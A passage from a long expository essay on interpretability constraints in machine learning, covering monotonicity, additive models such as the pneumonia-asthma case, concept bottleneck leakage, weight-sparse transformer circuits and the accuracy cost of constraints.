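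The right direction therefore depends on which features are in the model. If the lender later removes income, the modeller has to reconsider the constraint on loan size. Ustun and Rudin note that correlations between features often produce coefficients with signs that experts reject, and they treat this as a reason for sign constraints. Sometimes it is, but an expert may also reject a correct sign because they are thinking of the whole population, while the coefficient describes people who are alike in every other feature.

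A monotonicity constraint can also hide a fault in the data. Suppose a lender's database records missing payment histories as zero late payments. Of 1,000 borrowers recorded with zero, 800 really had no late payments, and 2% of them defaulted. The other 200 had no history on file, and 22% of them defaulted, so the default rate for the whole group is 6%. If 1,000 borrowers with one late payment default at a rate of 4%, an unconstrained curve falls from 6% to 4%, and someone is likely to ask why. A model constrained never to lower the risk as late payments increase predicts 5% for both groups, which looks plausible. Its estimate is still far too high for the 800 reliable borrowers, but the drop that could have led someone to check the data is no longer visible. An unexpected direction can also reveal a problem in medical data, as with the pneumonia model in which asthma appeared to protect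 patients.

A modeller can check for all three problems by training the model with and without the constraint and comparing the curves, particularly where the constrained curve is flat. Comparing accuracy alone is a weak check, because one wrong direction among many correct ones could change accuracy too little to notice. When Pazzani and colleagues deliberately reversed all their constraints, so that greater age counted against dementia, accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 88.1%.

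The constraint could also be softer. FOCL barred any condition that pointed the wrong way, however strong the evidence for it. Pazzani and colleagues planned to allow such a condition when no acceptable one was informative enough. This would make the interpretability constraint more like a penalty in the training objective. Inputs would no longer be guaranteed to act in the specified direction, so the softer version suits a doctor exploring data better than a lender who has promised applicants that paying on time will never count against them.

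### Whether monotonicity makes a network interpretable

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez make a stronger claim for monotonicity, that it lets people reason about one feature independently of the others. They think complex models are hard to interpret because features interact. In an ordinary network, a reader needs the values of the other features to know whether a given feature raises or lowers the prediction, but in a monotone network the direction is always the same.

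Their network, MonoNet, applies this constraint only to its later layers. The early layers are unconstrained and turn the inputs into a few learned features, three in one of the experiments. The output is monotone in those three, but the features have no names and can depend on the inputs in any way. To find out what a feature represents, the researchers rank the training cases by its value and look at what the highest cases have in common and what the lowest have in common. In a model that predicts high income, one learned feature was highest for women who had never married and lowest for married men, and higher values lowered the predicted chance of a high income.

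That gives a rough idea of the feature, but it is a post-hoc explanation of the unconstrained layers. A particular woman couldn't use it to work out how her prediction would change if she worked longer hours. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez acknowledge that the model isn't "fully" interpretable because its output isn't monotone in the original inputs. They didn't test it on people.

The MonoNet paper points out that the last layer of a standard network is already monotone in the paper's sense, and concludes that MonoNet can approximate anything an ordinary network with the same early layers can compute. This is good for accuracy, but it means that the constraint excludes hardly any relation between inputs and outputs. The early layers can still contain whatever made the ordinary network hard to follow.

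Rudin describes a spectrum of interpretable models, from those in which people understand how all the variables relate to one another to those that are only lightly constrained, such as models that must increase with a particular variable. The lightly constrained end seems right for a large network that is monotone in its actual inputs, since a reader knows the direction of each input's effect but not its size or how the effects combine. A reader learns less from MonoNet, because the directions it fixes belong to features that people first have to decipher.

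Rudin places monotonicity too low for the lender's grid, where two features and the constraint leave a model that can be written as 10 numbers. Most of that simplicity comes from having only two features, but without monotonicity, the same features could require a table of 100 decisions.

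## Additivity, causal structure and physical law

When a lender's model is monotone in late payments, the amount by which one more late payment raises an applicant's risk can still depend on everything else in her file, so she may not be able to work it out. An additive model removes most of this dependence because it sums a separate curve for each feature. Modellers can also restrict a model using what they know about causes or physical laws. These constraints suit features with a clear meaning, such as age or water pressure, but not single pixels, because nobody knows in advance how one pixel should affect the prediction.

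### How to read a curve

For a yes-or-no outcome, a generalised additive model usually has this form:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here $q$ is the predicted probability and the left-hand side is the *log-odds*. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve $f_j$ is a straight line. A person can read how much a feature adds to the log-odds from the height of its curve at the feature's value.

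In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model of this kind to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They shifted each curve so that its average over the training patients was zero. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 from 18 to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The starting value is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. If everything else contributes zero, the model gives a 45-year-old a risk of 7.8% and an 86-year-old a risk of 13.6%.

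The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. To find out which details to believe, Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 100 resampled versions of the data and plotted how much the curve varied. It varied widely above 90, where there were few patients, so they think the drop is probably overfitting. The jump at 67 may be real, perhaps because retirement changes people's insurance and how early they seek care.

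Curves can also expose quirks in the data. The heart rate curve was high at both extremes but flat from 40 to 120. No patient had a recorded rate in that range. Hospitals had entered 0 for 91% of patients, either because nobody measured the rate or because staff assumed it was normal.

### Contributions add in log-odds, not in probability

Suppose a lender's additive model starts at −2.2, adds 1.0 for two late payments and adds 0.8 for a short credit history:

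| Borrower | Log-odds | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.2 | 10% |
| Two late payments | −1.2 | 23% |
| Short history | −1.4 | 20% |
| Both | −0.4 | 40% |

The effects add up in log-odds but not in probabilities. Late payments alone raise the risk by 13 points and a short history alone by 10, but together they raise it by 30. So late payments raise the risk by 13 points for borrowers with a long history and by 20 for those with a short one. A reader who thinks in probabilities will see an interaction, although the model has none in log-odds.

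Dervovic and colleagues tested how much this matters in the 36-person study mentioned earlier. The participants were AI researchers and practitioners at JP Morgan, where Dervovic and colleagues also worked. Participants saw the coefficients of two-feature models, along with an input and the model's output for it, and judged whether a change in one feature would raise or lower the output, and by roughly how much. Each logistic regression came with a *linearised* version, which replaces the S-shaped conversion to probability with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. Dividing a coefficient by about 5.2 then gives the change in probability. In the lender's example, late payments would add 19 percentage points and a short history 15, for every borrower who stays between the cut-offs.

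People judged the direction of the change almost equally well with the linearised and logistic models. They judged its size better with the linearised models, by 23 to 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the logistic models, the most common answer was "don't know".

These results are a good reason not to publish bare coefficients and call the model transparent. They are weaker evidence that people can't understand logistic models, because the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of model they were seeing. Someone who guessed that the coefficients added up would have been right about the linearised model but wrong about the logistic one. A lender could publish a table that converts log-odds to probabilities, as Caruana and colleagues do, but the study didn't test whether that would close the gap.

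Linearising also has a drawback, because it turns risks below about 7% into 0 and those above 93% into 1. On one set of consumer loans, about 80% of the predictions from some linearised models were exactly 0 or 1. A lender that needs to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk couldn't use such a model.

### Pairwise terms

Some effects really do depend on a second feature, and a modeller can add terms for pairs:

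$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Ten features form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), and the 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035. Caruana and colleagues fitted the single curves first, ranked the pairs by how well they accounted for the remaining error, and kept 10. A reader can view each pair as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. The map for age and cancer shows that risk is highest for the youngest patients among those with cancer, but rises with age among the rest.

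Modellers usually limit interactions to pairs of features. Sudjianto and Zhang point out that effects of three or more features are hard to plot, and people struggle to reason about interactions among many features even with graphs.

Pairs also make the single curves a less reliable guide. Caruana (2017) explains in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that the same predictions can be divided between curves and pairs in many ways. For example, a lender's model could add 0.5 for late payments in the late-payment curve, or it could leave that curve flat and add 0.5 at every income level in the map for late payments and income. Every borrower would get the same prediction, but a reader who looked only at the flat curve would conclude that late payments don't matter. Caruana's method moves as much of the effect as possible into the single curves, so the maps hold only the remainder.

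### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia data came from a project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia.

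The pattern in the data was real because patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they had no way to find out what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, so a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective. They therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that a modeller could set to zero or make positive.

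Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 patients from that project, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. A doctor can see the problem in the graph for asthma without studying the model's other 55 terms. Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the model by removing the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. They also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, two effects that the original project had missed. They suspect that early or aggressive treatment is again the reason, and would edit those terms if further investigation confirmed it.

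Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Caruana says the unedited model is good for health insurers, who presumably want to predict deaths under the care patients actually get. He also insists on keeping suspect features in the model, probably because if asthma were missing from the data, a related feature such as wheezing could absorb part of its effect, and people would have no asthma graph to help them notice the problem.

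The case is strong evidence that readable models help people find dangerous patterns, though people found this one in a rule before they saw it in an additive curve. The discovery also depended on readers who already knew that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients. They might not have questioned an equally misleading curve for an obscure blood test. The repair involves guesswork because most asthmatic patients went to intensive care, so the data offer little evidence of how they would have fared without it. Setting the term to zero treats them as average patients, which still understates their risk.

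### Causal constraints

A modeller who knows how the asthma pattern arose could try to keep a model from learning it by using a *causal constraint*, which restricts the model to relations that fit a stated account of what causes what. Suppose 1,000 patients have asthma. 900 of them go to intensive care, where 5% die, and 100 stay on an ordinary ward, where 20% die, so 6.5% die overall. Patients without asthma all stay on the ward, and 11% of them die. A model that uses only asthma as an input will learn that asthma is protective.

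The modeller believes asthma affects survival in two ways, by making pneumonia more dangerous and by getting patients into intensive care, so she allows only models that include the type of care as a feature. To predict who needs admission, she sets care to "ordinary ward" for every patient. The predicted risk becomes 20% with asthma and 11% without, so asthma now counts as a danger. She applies the constraint in training through her choice of model family, and the model can be additive or of any other type.

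The result is reliable only if the causal account behind it is right. If doctors kept the mildest asthmatic cases on the ward, 20% is too low for the others, and the training error would not reveal this. Assigning care at random would settle the question, but Caruana and colleagues note that this is usually unethical. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest the weaker approach of preferring features that a causal analysis has identified as causes.

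Without such an analysis, a curve is no more causal than the coefficient in Lipton's flu example. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves would change if they added or removed correlated features.

### Physical constraints

Rudin and colleagues include the laws of physics among possible interpretability constraints. One simple physical constraint is that units must match. Suppose an engineer wants to use a pendulum's length, its mass and the strength of gravity to predict how long it takes to swing back and forth. The only way to get an answer in seconds from these three quantities is to multiply the square root of length divided by gravity by a plain number. Mass drops out because no other quantity has kilograms in its units to cancel it. This leaves a single formula with one number to fit, which is about 6.28 for small swings.

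When the known law is an equation that describes change, modellers often add it to the training objective of a neural network. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs* (2026) gives the usual form, a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \mathcal{L}_f + \mathcal{L}_b$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_0$ measures the error on the data, $\mathcal{L}_f$ measures how far the network's output departs from the equation, and $\mathcal{L}_b$ measures how far it departs from known starting or boundary values. For example, a network might predict the temperature of a cup of coffee in a room at 20 degrees. Under the law of cooling, the coffee might cool per minute by a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the room's, so at 70 degrees it should be cooling by 5 degrees per minute. If the network's curve falls by only 4 degrees per minute at that point,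 the difference of 1 adds to $\mathcal{L}_f$. A wrong starting temperature adds to $\mathcal{L}_b$.

Because these terms are penalties, the trained network can still violate the physical law. According to *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), training checks the equation only at sampled points, and large errors can remain where those points are sparse. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) warns that small violations can also build up when a component feeds into a larger system.

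Other methods enforce the law exactly. Suppose 10 litres of water per second enter a pipe junction, and a network predicts that 6.2 leave by one pipe and 3.6 by another, which is 0.2 too few. *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) proposes replacing the prediction with the nearest one that obeys the conservation law, here 6.3 and 3.7. Alternatively, the network could predict only the first flow, 6.2, and the second could be calculated by subtraction, which gives 3.8.

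### Plausible or understandable

The pendulum formula is easy to follow, but the junction network could have a million weights, which would make it unreadable even if it conserved water exactly. Gambhir and colleagues make a similar point about physics-informed models, which they consider easier than ordinary networks to relate to known physics, but less interpretable than simple formulas with a few parameters. Obeying a physical law makes a network's predictions more plausible without showing how it arrives at them. The asthma term, by contrast, was easy for anybody to understand, but no doctor would have accepted it.

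A defender of physical constraints can reply that each one lets readers rule out something the model might otherwise do. The engineer knows, without inspecting the weights, that the predicted outflows will always add up to the inflow. This is knowledge about the model that holds for every possible input, which testing a sample of inputs could not establish. The constraint must be exact, though, because a penalty for violations supports only the claim that they were small on the inputs somebody checked.

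How much the reader learns then depends on how much the constraint leaves open. At the junction, anyone who knows the inflow and one outflow can work out the other, but not why the network predicted 6.3 rather than 5. In a system of 1,000 pipes and 300 junctions, conservation still leaves at least 700 flows undetermined. Additivity excludes far more. With ten features of ten levels each, an unrestricted model could need a table of 10 billion predictions, while an additive one needs only a starting value and ten curves of ten heights each. So the reply is right in principle, but it justifies calling a model interpretable only when the part left open is small enough to read.

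### Letting experts set the list

Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, propose that experts in each industry write down the constraints a model must satisfy, and that a model counts as interpretable only if it satisfies all of them. Their own list for insurance has six requirements:

- an exact description of how each feature affects the output
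- a clear account of which interactions the model uses and what they do
- a ranking of the features by importance
- sparsity
- monotonicity where actuaries know the direction
- smoothness, so that prices don't jump about as a feature changes

Their model gives each chosen feature and each chosen pair its own small neural network and adds up the outputs. A reader can plot what each small network does without having to understand its weights. For features whose effect has a known direction, they use interpolated tables that guarantee that direction, and they encourage smoothness by penalising sharp bends. They also penalise overlap between a feature's own curve and the pairwise terms that include it, which reduces the ambiguity that Caruana described.

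To keep the model sparse, they select single features first and consider a pair only if both features have been selected. This saves computing time, but it could miss pairs like the two biomarkers described earlier, which are useful only together.

People can check a model against this list, but it mixes requirements that make a model understandable with requirements that make it plausible. Exact descriptions and sparsity help a reader follow the model. Laub and colleagues include monotonicity and smoothness as practical requirements, so that actuaries can justify the results to stakeholders. An insurer might reasonably want both kinds, but a smooth curve in the expected direction could still misrepresent what drives claims.

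People who agree that a model meets all six criteria can still disagree about which criteria belong on the list. Laub and colleagues drew theirs from research on interpretable machine learning and from the pricing models that actuaries already consider interpretable, so the list reflects what actuaries are used to reading. A policyholder might care more about working out what one more claim would cost her, and none of the six criteria requires anyone to check that she can.

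## Images and text, where single inputs carry no meaning

The constraints that suit tables of named features achieve little with images, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. A sparse model that used only five of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 photo would be useless, because moving the camera slightly would change which part of the scene each pixel shows. Making the model monotone in a pixel doesn't help either, since a bright pixel could be a white gull over dark water or the sky behind a crow. An additive model can't detect an edge, where two neighbouring pixels differ, for the same reason that it can't capture two biomarkers that predict a disease only when exactly one of them is high.

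A single word means more than a single pixel, but its effect depends on the words around it, as with "good" in "not good". A language model also represents each word as a list of numbers that mean nothing individually.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, point out that there are also too many possible inputs. A black-and-white image of just 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, so nobody could check whether a person can predict a model's output for all of them. They propose compressing the image into a few variables that keep what matters for the task and mean the same to the model as to its user. The constraint then applies to these variables, so the network can process pixels in any way but has to make its prediction from quantities that a person can recognise.

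### Prototype networks

A prototype network makes its prediction from how closely parts of a picture resemble stored examples. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *This Looks Like That* (2019) and used it to identify bird species. It works in three steps:

1. Ordinary network layers turn the photo into a coarse grid, such as 7 by 7, and describe the area around each cell with a list of numbers.
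2. The network compares every cell with its *prototypes*, which are lists of the same kind, ten for each species. For each prototype, it keeps the closest match and converts the distance into a similarity score.
3. A linear layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up to give each species a total.

During training, the method replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real photo of its species, so that people can look at it. Suppose a new photo scores 3 for similarity to a herring gull's bill and 2 for similarity to its pink legs. If both scores have a weight of 1, the herring gull gets 5 points. A birdwatcher can look at the two parts of the photo that matched and might notice that the part matched to the legs shows a twig.

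The last step is as easy to follow as a points score, and Chen and colleagues reported accuracy only a few percentage points below that of the same networks without prototypes. But the similarity scores come from unconstrained layers, and two patches score as similar when the network's numbers for them are close. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues showed that image compression people barely notice could change what the network treated as similar. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim and colleagues asked people to rate the matches and found a gap between their judgements of similarity and the network's. Even when a match looks right, the birdwatcher can't tell whether it depends on the bill's colour, its shape or the water behind it.

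### Concept bottleneck models

Naming the intermediate variables would remove that ambiguity. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks to predict named concepts and then predict the label from those concepts alone. For a bird, the concepts include wing colour and bill shape. For a knee x-ray, they include bone spurs and joint narrowing, and the label is the severity of arthritis.

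This requires people to label the training images with concepts as well as outcomes, but it lets a doctor correct the model while using it. If the model predicts no bone spurs and the doctor sees one, she can change that entry and the model will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues found that the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays but made the bird model somewhat less accurate.

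The part that predicts the label can be a small linear model or a tree, so the earlier methods for named features apply to it. An ordinary network still predicts the concepts, and the reader has to trust that each concept contains what its name describes and nothing else.

### Concepts that leak

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that training often puts extra information about the input into the concepts because this improves the final predictions. This is usually called *leakage*.

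Suppose a model has to separate two equally common species that both have red wings, and its only concept is "has a red wing". The first part of the model outputs 0.90 for every bird of species A and 0.99 for every bird of species B. Both outputs count as yes, so the concept predictions are perfectly accurate. Knowing that a bird has a red wing doesn't help tell the species apart, but the second part of the model can separate them perfectly with a cut-off at 0.95. A person who reads "red wing, therefore species B" can't tell that the decision depended on the difference between 0.90 and 0.99.

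Leakage also undermines the human corrections that make these models attractive. If a birdwatcher confirms that a bird of species A has a red wing and changes the red-wing score from 0.90 to 1, the model incorrectly switches its prediction to species B.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage, *task leakage*, as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

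where $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the network's version of it, $Y$ the label, and $I$ the amount of information that one variable gives about another. In the example, the true concept gives 0 bits about the species and the predicted one gives 1 bit. There is also *inter-concept leakage*, in which the network's version of one concept reveals more about another than the true labels would.

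*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" bottlenecks, which round each concept to yes or no before using it. Rounding would stop the leak in the example, but the model would then have to guess between the two species and would be right half the time. The underlying problem is that the list of concepts is too short. For this reason, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that well-controlled task leakage can be useful when the concepts are incomplete, but calls leakage between concepts always undesirable. Accepting task leakage is reasonable if accuracy is the main goal, but it's less helpful to someone who chose a concept model to find out why it made a prediction, because the leaked information doesn't correspond to any named concept.

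Later designs that aim for higher accuracy can make leakage worse. *Concept embedding models* describe each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, which leaves more room for extra information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences between them mean little. A fourth design scored only 0.002, but its low score isn't reassuring because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

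A modeller can't detect leakage by checking concept accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) suggests starting with the concepts least correlated with the label. The modeller trains one simple classifier on the true values of these concepts and another on the network's predicted values. If the second classifier predicts the label better, the concepts are leaking. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, warn that leakage estimates depend on the classifier used.

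### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Concept models need someone to choose the concepts in advance, which is hard for a language model that has to handle any subject. OpenAI researchers constrained the connections inside the network and then looked for concepts in what it learned.

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which combine layers of neurons with *attention heads* that copy information from earlier tokens. In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, and a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things.

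In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, tightening the limit as training went on. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Like the L0 penalty on a linear model, this method limits the number of non-zero weights, but it restricts connections between internal parts rather than the number of inputs.

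They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of internal parts, that could do the task while every other part was frozen at its average value. At any given level of performance, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

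One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and people can follow all of it. For each token, an early layer computes one value for whether it is a quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, which determines the closing mark.

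Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and predicts two if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. With 10 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so the model gets both cases right. With 40 tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.05, so the model should wrongly predict one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit is, because the researchers used their explanation to predict something they hadn't used to build it.

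Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They only partly understood the third, which tracks a variable's type. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, and the team could not yet keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. However, making the network larger while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits.

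### Whether the small circuits are real

Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though on one of three tasks the advantage was slight. Drori then tested the method on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Since the method can find a small circuit for a task the model never learned, it may be creating circuits by deleting parts of the model rather than uncovering circuits that were already there.

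Drori also used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The prompts used to find the circuits always named one man and one woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, probably because they predicted the pronoun for the gender opposite to that of the second name. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it must have predicted the pronoun in some other way.

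As Drori says, these results count against the deletion method, not against sparse training. He also set deleted parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. He suspects that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but also much larger ones, with around 100 nodes for the choice between "he" and "she". Experiments on individual parts of the quotation-mark and bracket circuits provide further support for those circuits. The 16-fold difference in size has less support because it depends on the method Drori criticises.

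In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested one weight at a time rather than circuits. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%.

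On fresh text, rules reliably passed for 15.0% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparsity clearly helped, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no rule that passed. Some of them may have a role that the rules couldn't express, since each rule could only test nearby tokens. Even when a rule passes, the reader learns only when the weight matters and still has to work out what it does.

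A less demanding constraint limits how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer fire for each token. A language model described each of 100 neurons, then used the descriptions to predict whether each neuron would fire on new examples. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for random guessing. The sparse model needed neuron layers eight times as wide to match the dense model's text predictions.

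Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of the model's probability for "eat" after the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The median circuit in 15 further examples had 12 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues found these circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, so Drori's doubts apply to them too. The descriptions of single neurons don't depend on that step, so they are the stronger result, although a language model judged them, not a person.

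### How long a complete explanation has to be

These studies explain single tasks, neurons or weights. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) shows why publishing all of a model's weights wouldn't help a human reader, even though anyone with the weights and the code can compute every output. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. Someone reading English nonstop at a normal speed takes in about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take about 14 years. By comparison, the record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

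This disposes of the idea that publishing weights makes a model interpretable, but it doesn't rule out a much shorter description that is just as complete. Suzuki and Wang's main theorem addresses that possibility. They claim that four things can't all be true together: the task is complex, the model performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret that explanation. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

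$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y \mid X)] + \mathbb{E}[\text{length of explanation}] \ge \mathbb{E}[C(Y \mid X)]$$

Here $X$ is a prompt, $Y$ is a correct answer, and $Q$ is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The first term is small when the model predicts well. $C(Y \mid X)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the answer, the length of the shortest program that produces it from the prompt.

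The inequality holds because a complete explanation, plus a code that picks out the right answer from the model's probabilities, is enough to produce the answer. Together, they can't be shorter than the shortest description that produces it. If an answer has a complexity of 1,000 bits and a good model leaves only 200 bits of uncertainty, the explanation needs about 800 bits.

The argument relies on three assumptions. The first is that an explanation is completely faithful only if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. The second is that an explanation must be short to be interpretable, though a short one may still be unreadable. The third is that the task is complex. Suzuki and Wang can't calculate its complexity, so they offer this as a hypothesis, noting that computers generated text poorly until large language models arrived.

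The first assumption is much stricter than most users need. A judge doesn't have to know the fifth decimal place of every probability. The bound is also weaker than the 56 billion bits might suggest. A program can always print the answer, so $C(Y \mid X)$ is never much larger than the answer. For a one-page reply, the minimum explanation length set by the inequality is therefore not much more than a page, which people can read. Applying the inequality to thousands of prompts together would give a larger bound for an explanation of the whole model, but nobody can calculate how large.

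Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should give up on complete faithfulness and instead explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They also want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. This is sensible advice for large models, even if the theorem doesn't settle the matter. The bracket circuit is a good example of a useful partial explanation.

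A constraint can shorten a model's complete description, but not enough to make it practical to read. Suppose a sparse model has 10 million non-zero weights, or one in every 1,000 of its weights. Recording each non-zero weight takes 8 bits for its value and about 11 for its position, for a total of roughly 190 million bits. Reading this would still take more than two weeks without sleep, and the model would be far less capable than the ones people use.

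### What remains of the constraint for large networks

Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse training to produce a leading model. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and then looking for the same circuits in larger dense ones. They also suggest training a sparse model to mirror a dense one on a narrow but important subject, such as deception. In an early test, they linked a small sparse model to a dense one and changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark. When they carried this change over to the dense model, it became much more likely to output the other mark.

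Some constraints may reduce performance less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes each attention head in an already trained language model attend to only a few tokens, with performance close to the original model's. It also describes an earlier method that encouraged neurons to specialise. This suppressed unwanted signals in other neurons, but a later step in the network could amplify them again. Constraining one part of a network can therefore just move the problem to another part, much as information leaks through a concept bottleneck.

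Other researchers study ordinary trained networks, the kind people use. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of features from *sparse autoencoders*, second networks trained to re-express a model's activity in simpler parts. If they are right, dense models may be easier to take apart than many people assumed. The weight-sparsity project accepts the need to train a special model because the resulting circuits are so clean, but even its own post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this need "a downside of our approach".

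Studying a trained network through a second one is open to Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a popular kind of replacement network on a toy problem where the true computation is known. The replacement matched the original's outputs but could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations, misrepresenting how the original worked.

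This objection still partly applies to the sparse transformers. Finding the quotation-mark circuit requires deleting most of the network, so the circuit is a post-hoc explanation, although the constraint made the network easier to explain. The Guide Labs language model is closer to an interpretable model in the strict sense, because an auditor can read what each named concept contributes without using a second model. The auditor would still have to test whether each concept contains only what its name describes.

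## What the constraints cost in accuracy

Sparse transformers need far more computation than dense ones to predict equally well. For tables of named features, the disadvantage of constraints is usually much smaller, and researchers disagree about whether there has to be one. DARPA, the US defence research agency, published a chart in which models become less accurate as they become easier to explain. Rudin objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units.

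Rudin and colleagues accept that very small models usually lose accuracy, but reject the claim that interpretable models in general do. People often confuse the two claims, though the first can be true without the second. A modeller who finds three rules too few can use twelve, or switch to an additive model, and still have something people can follow. But if nurses have to memorise a score, it must be kept small from the start, and their hospital should expect to lose some accuracy.

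### Why the same constraint can help or hurt

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability. They assume that somebody has already judged which models in a family $\mathcal{H}$ are interpretable, and ask what happens when training can choose only from those. They split a trained model's error rate on new cases, $R(h)$, into two parts:

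$$R(h) = R^{*}(\mathcal{H}) + \big(R(h) - R^{*}(\mathcal{H})\big)$$

The first part, the *approximation error*, is the lowest error rate that any model in the family could achieve. A constraint can raise this minimum but never lower it. The second part, the *estimation error*, is how much higher the trained model's error rate is than that minimum. It arises because the training cases are only a sample. A constraint often reduces it by leaving fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

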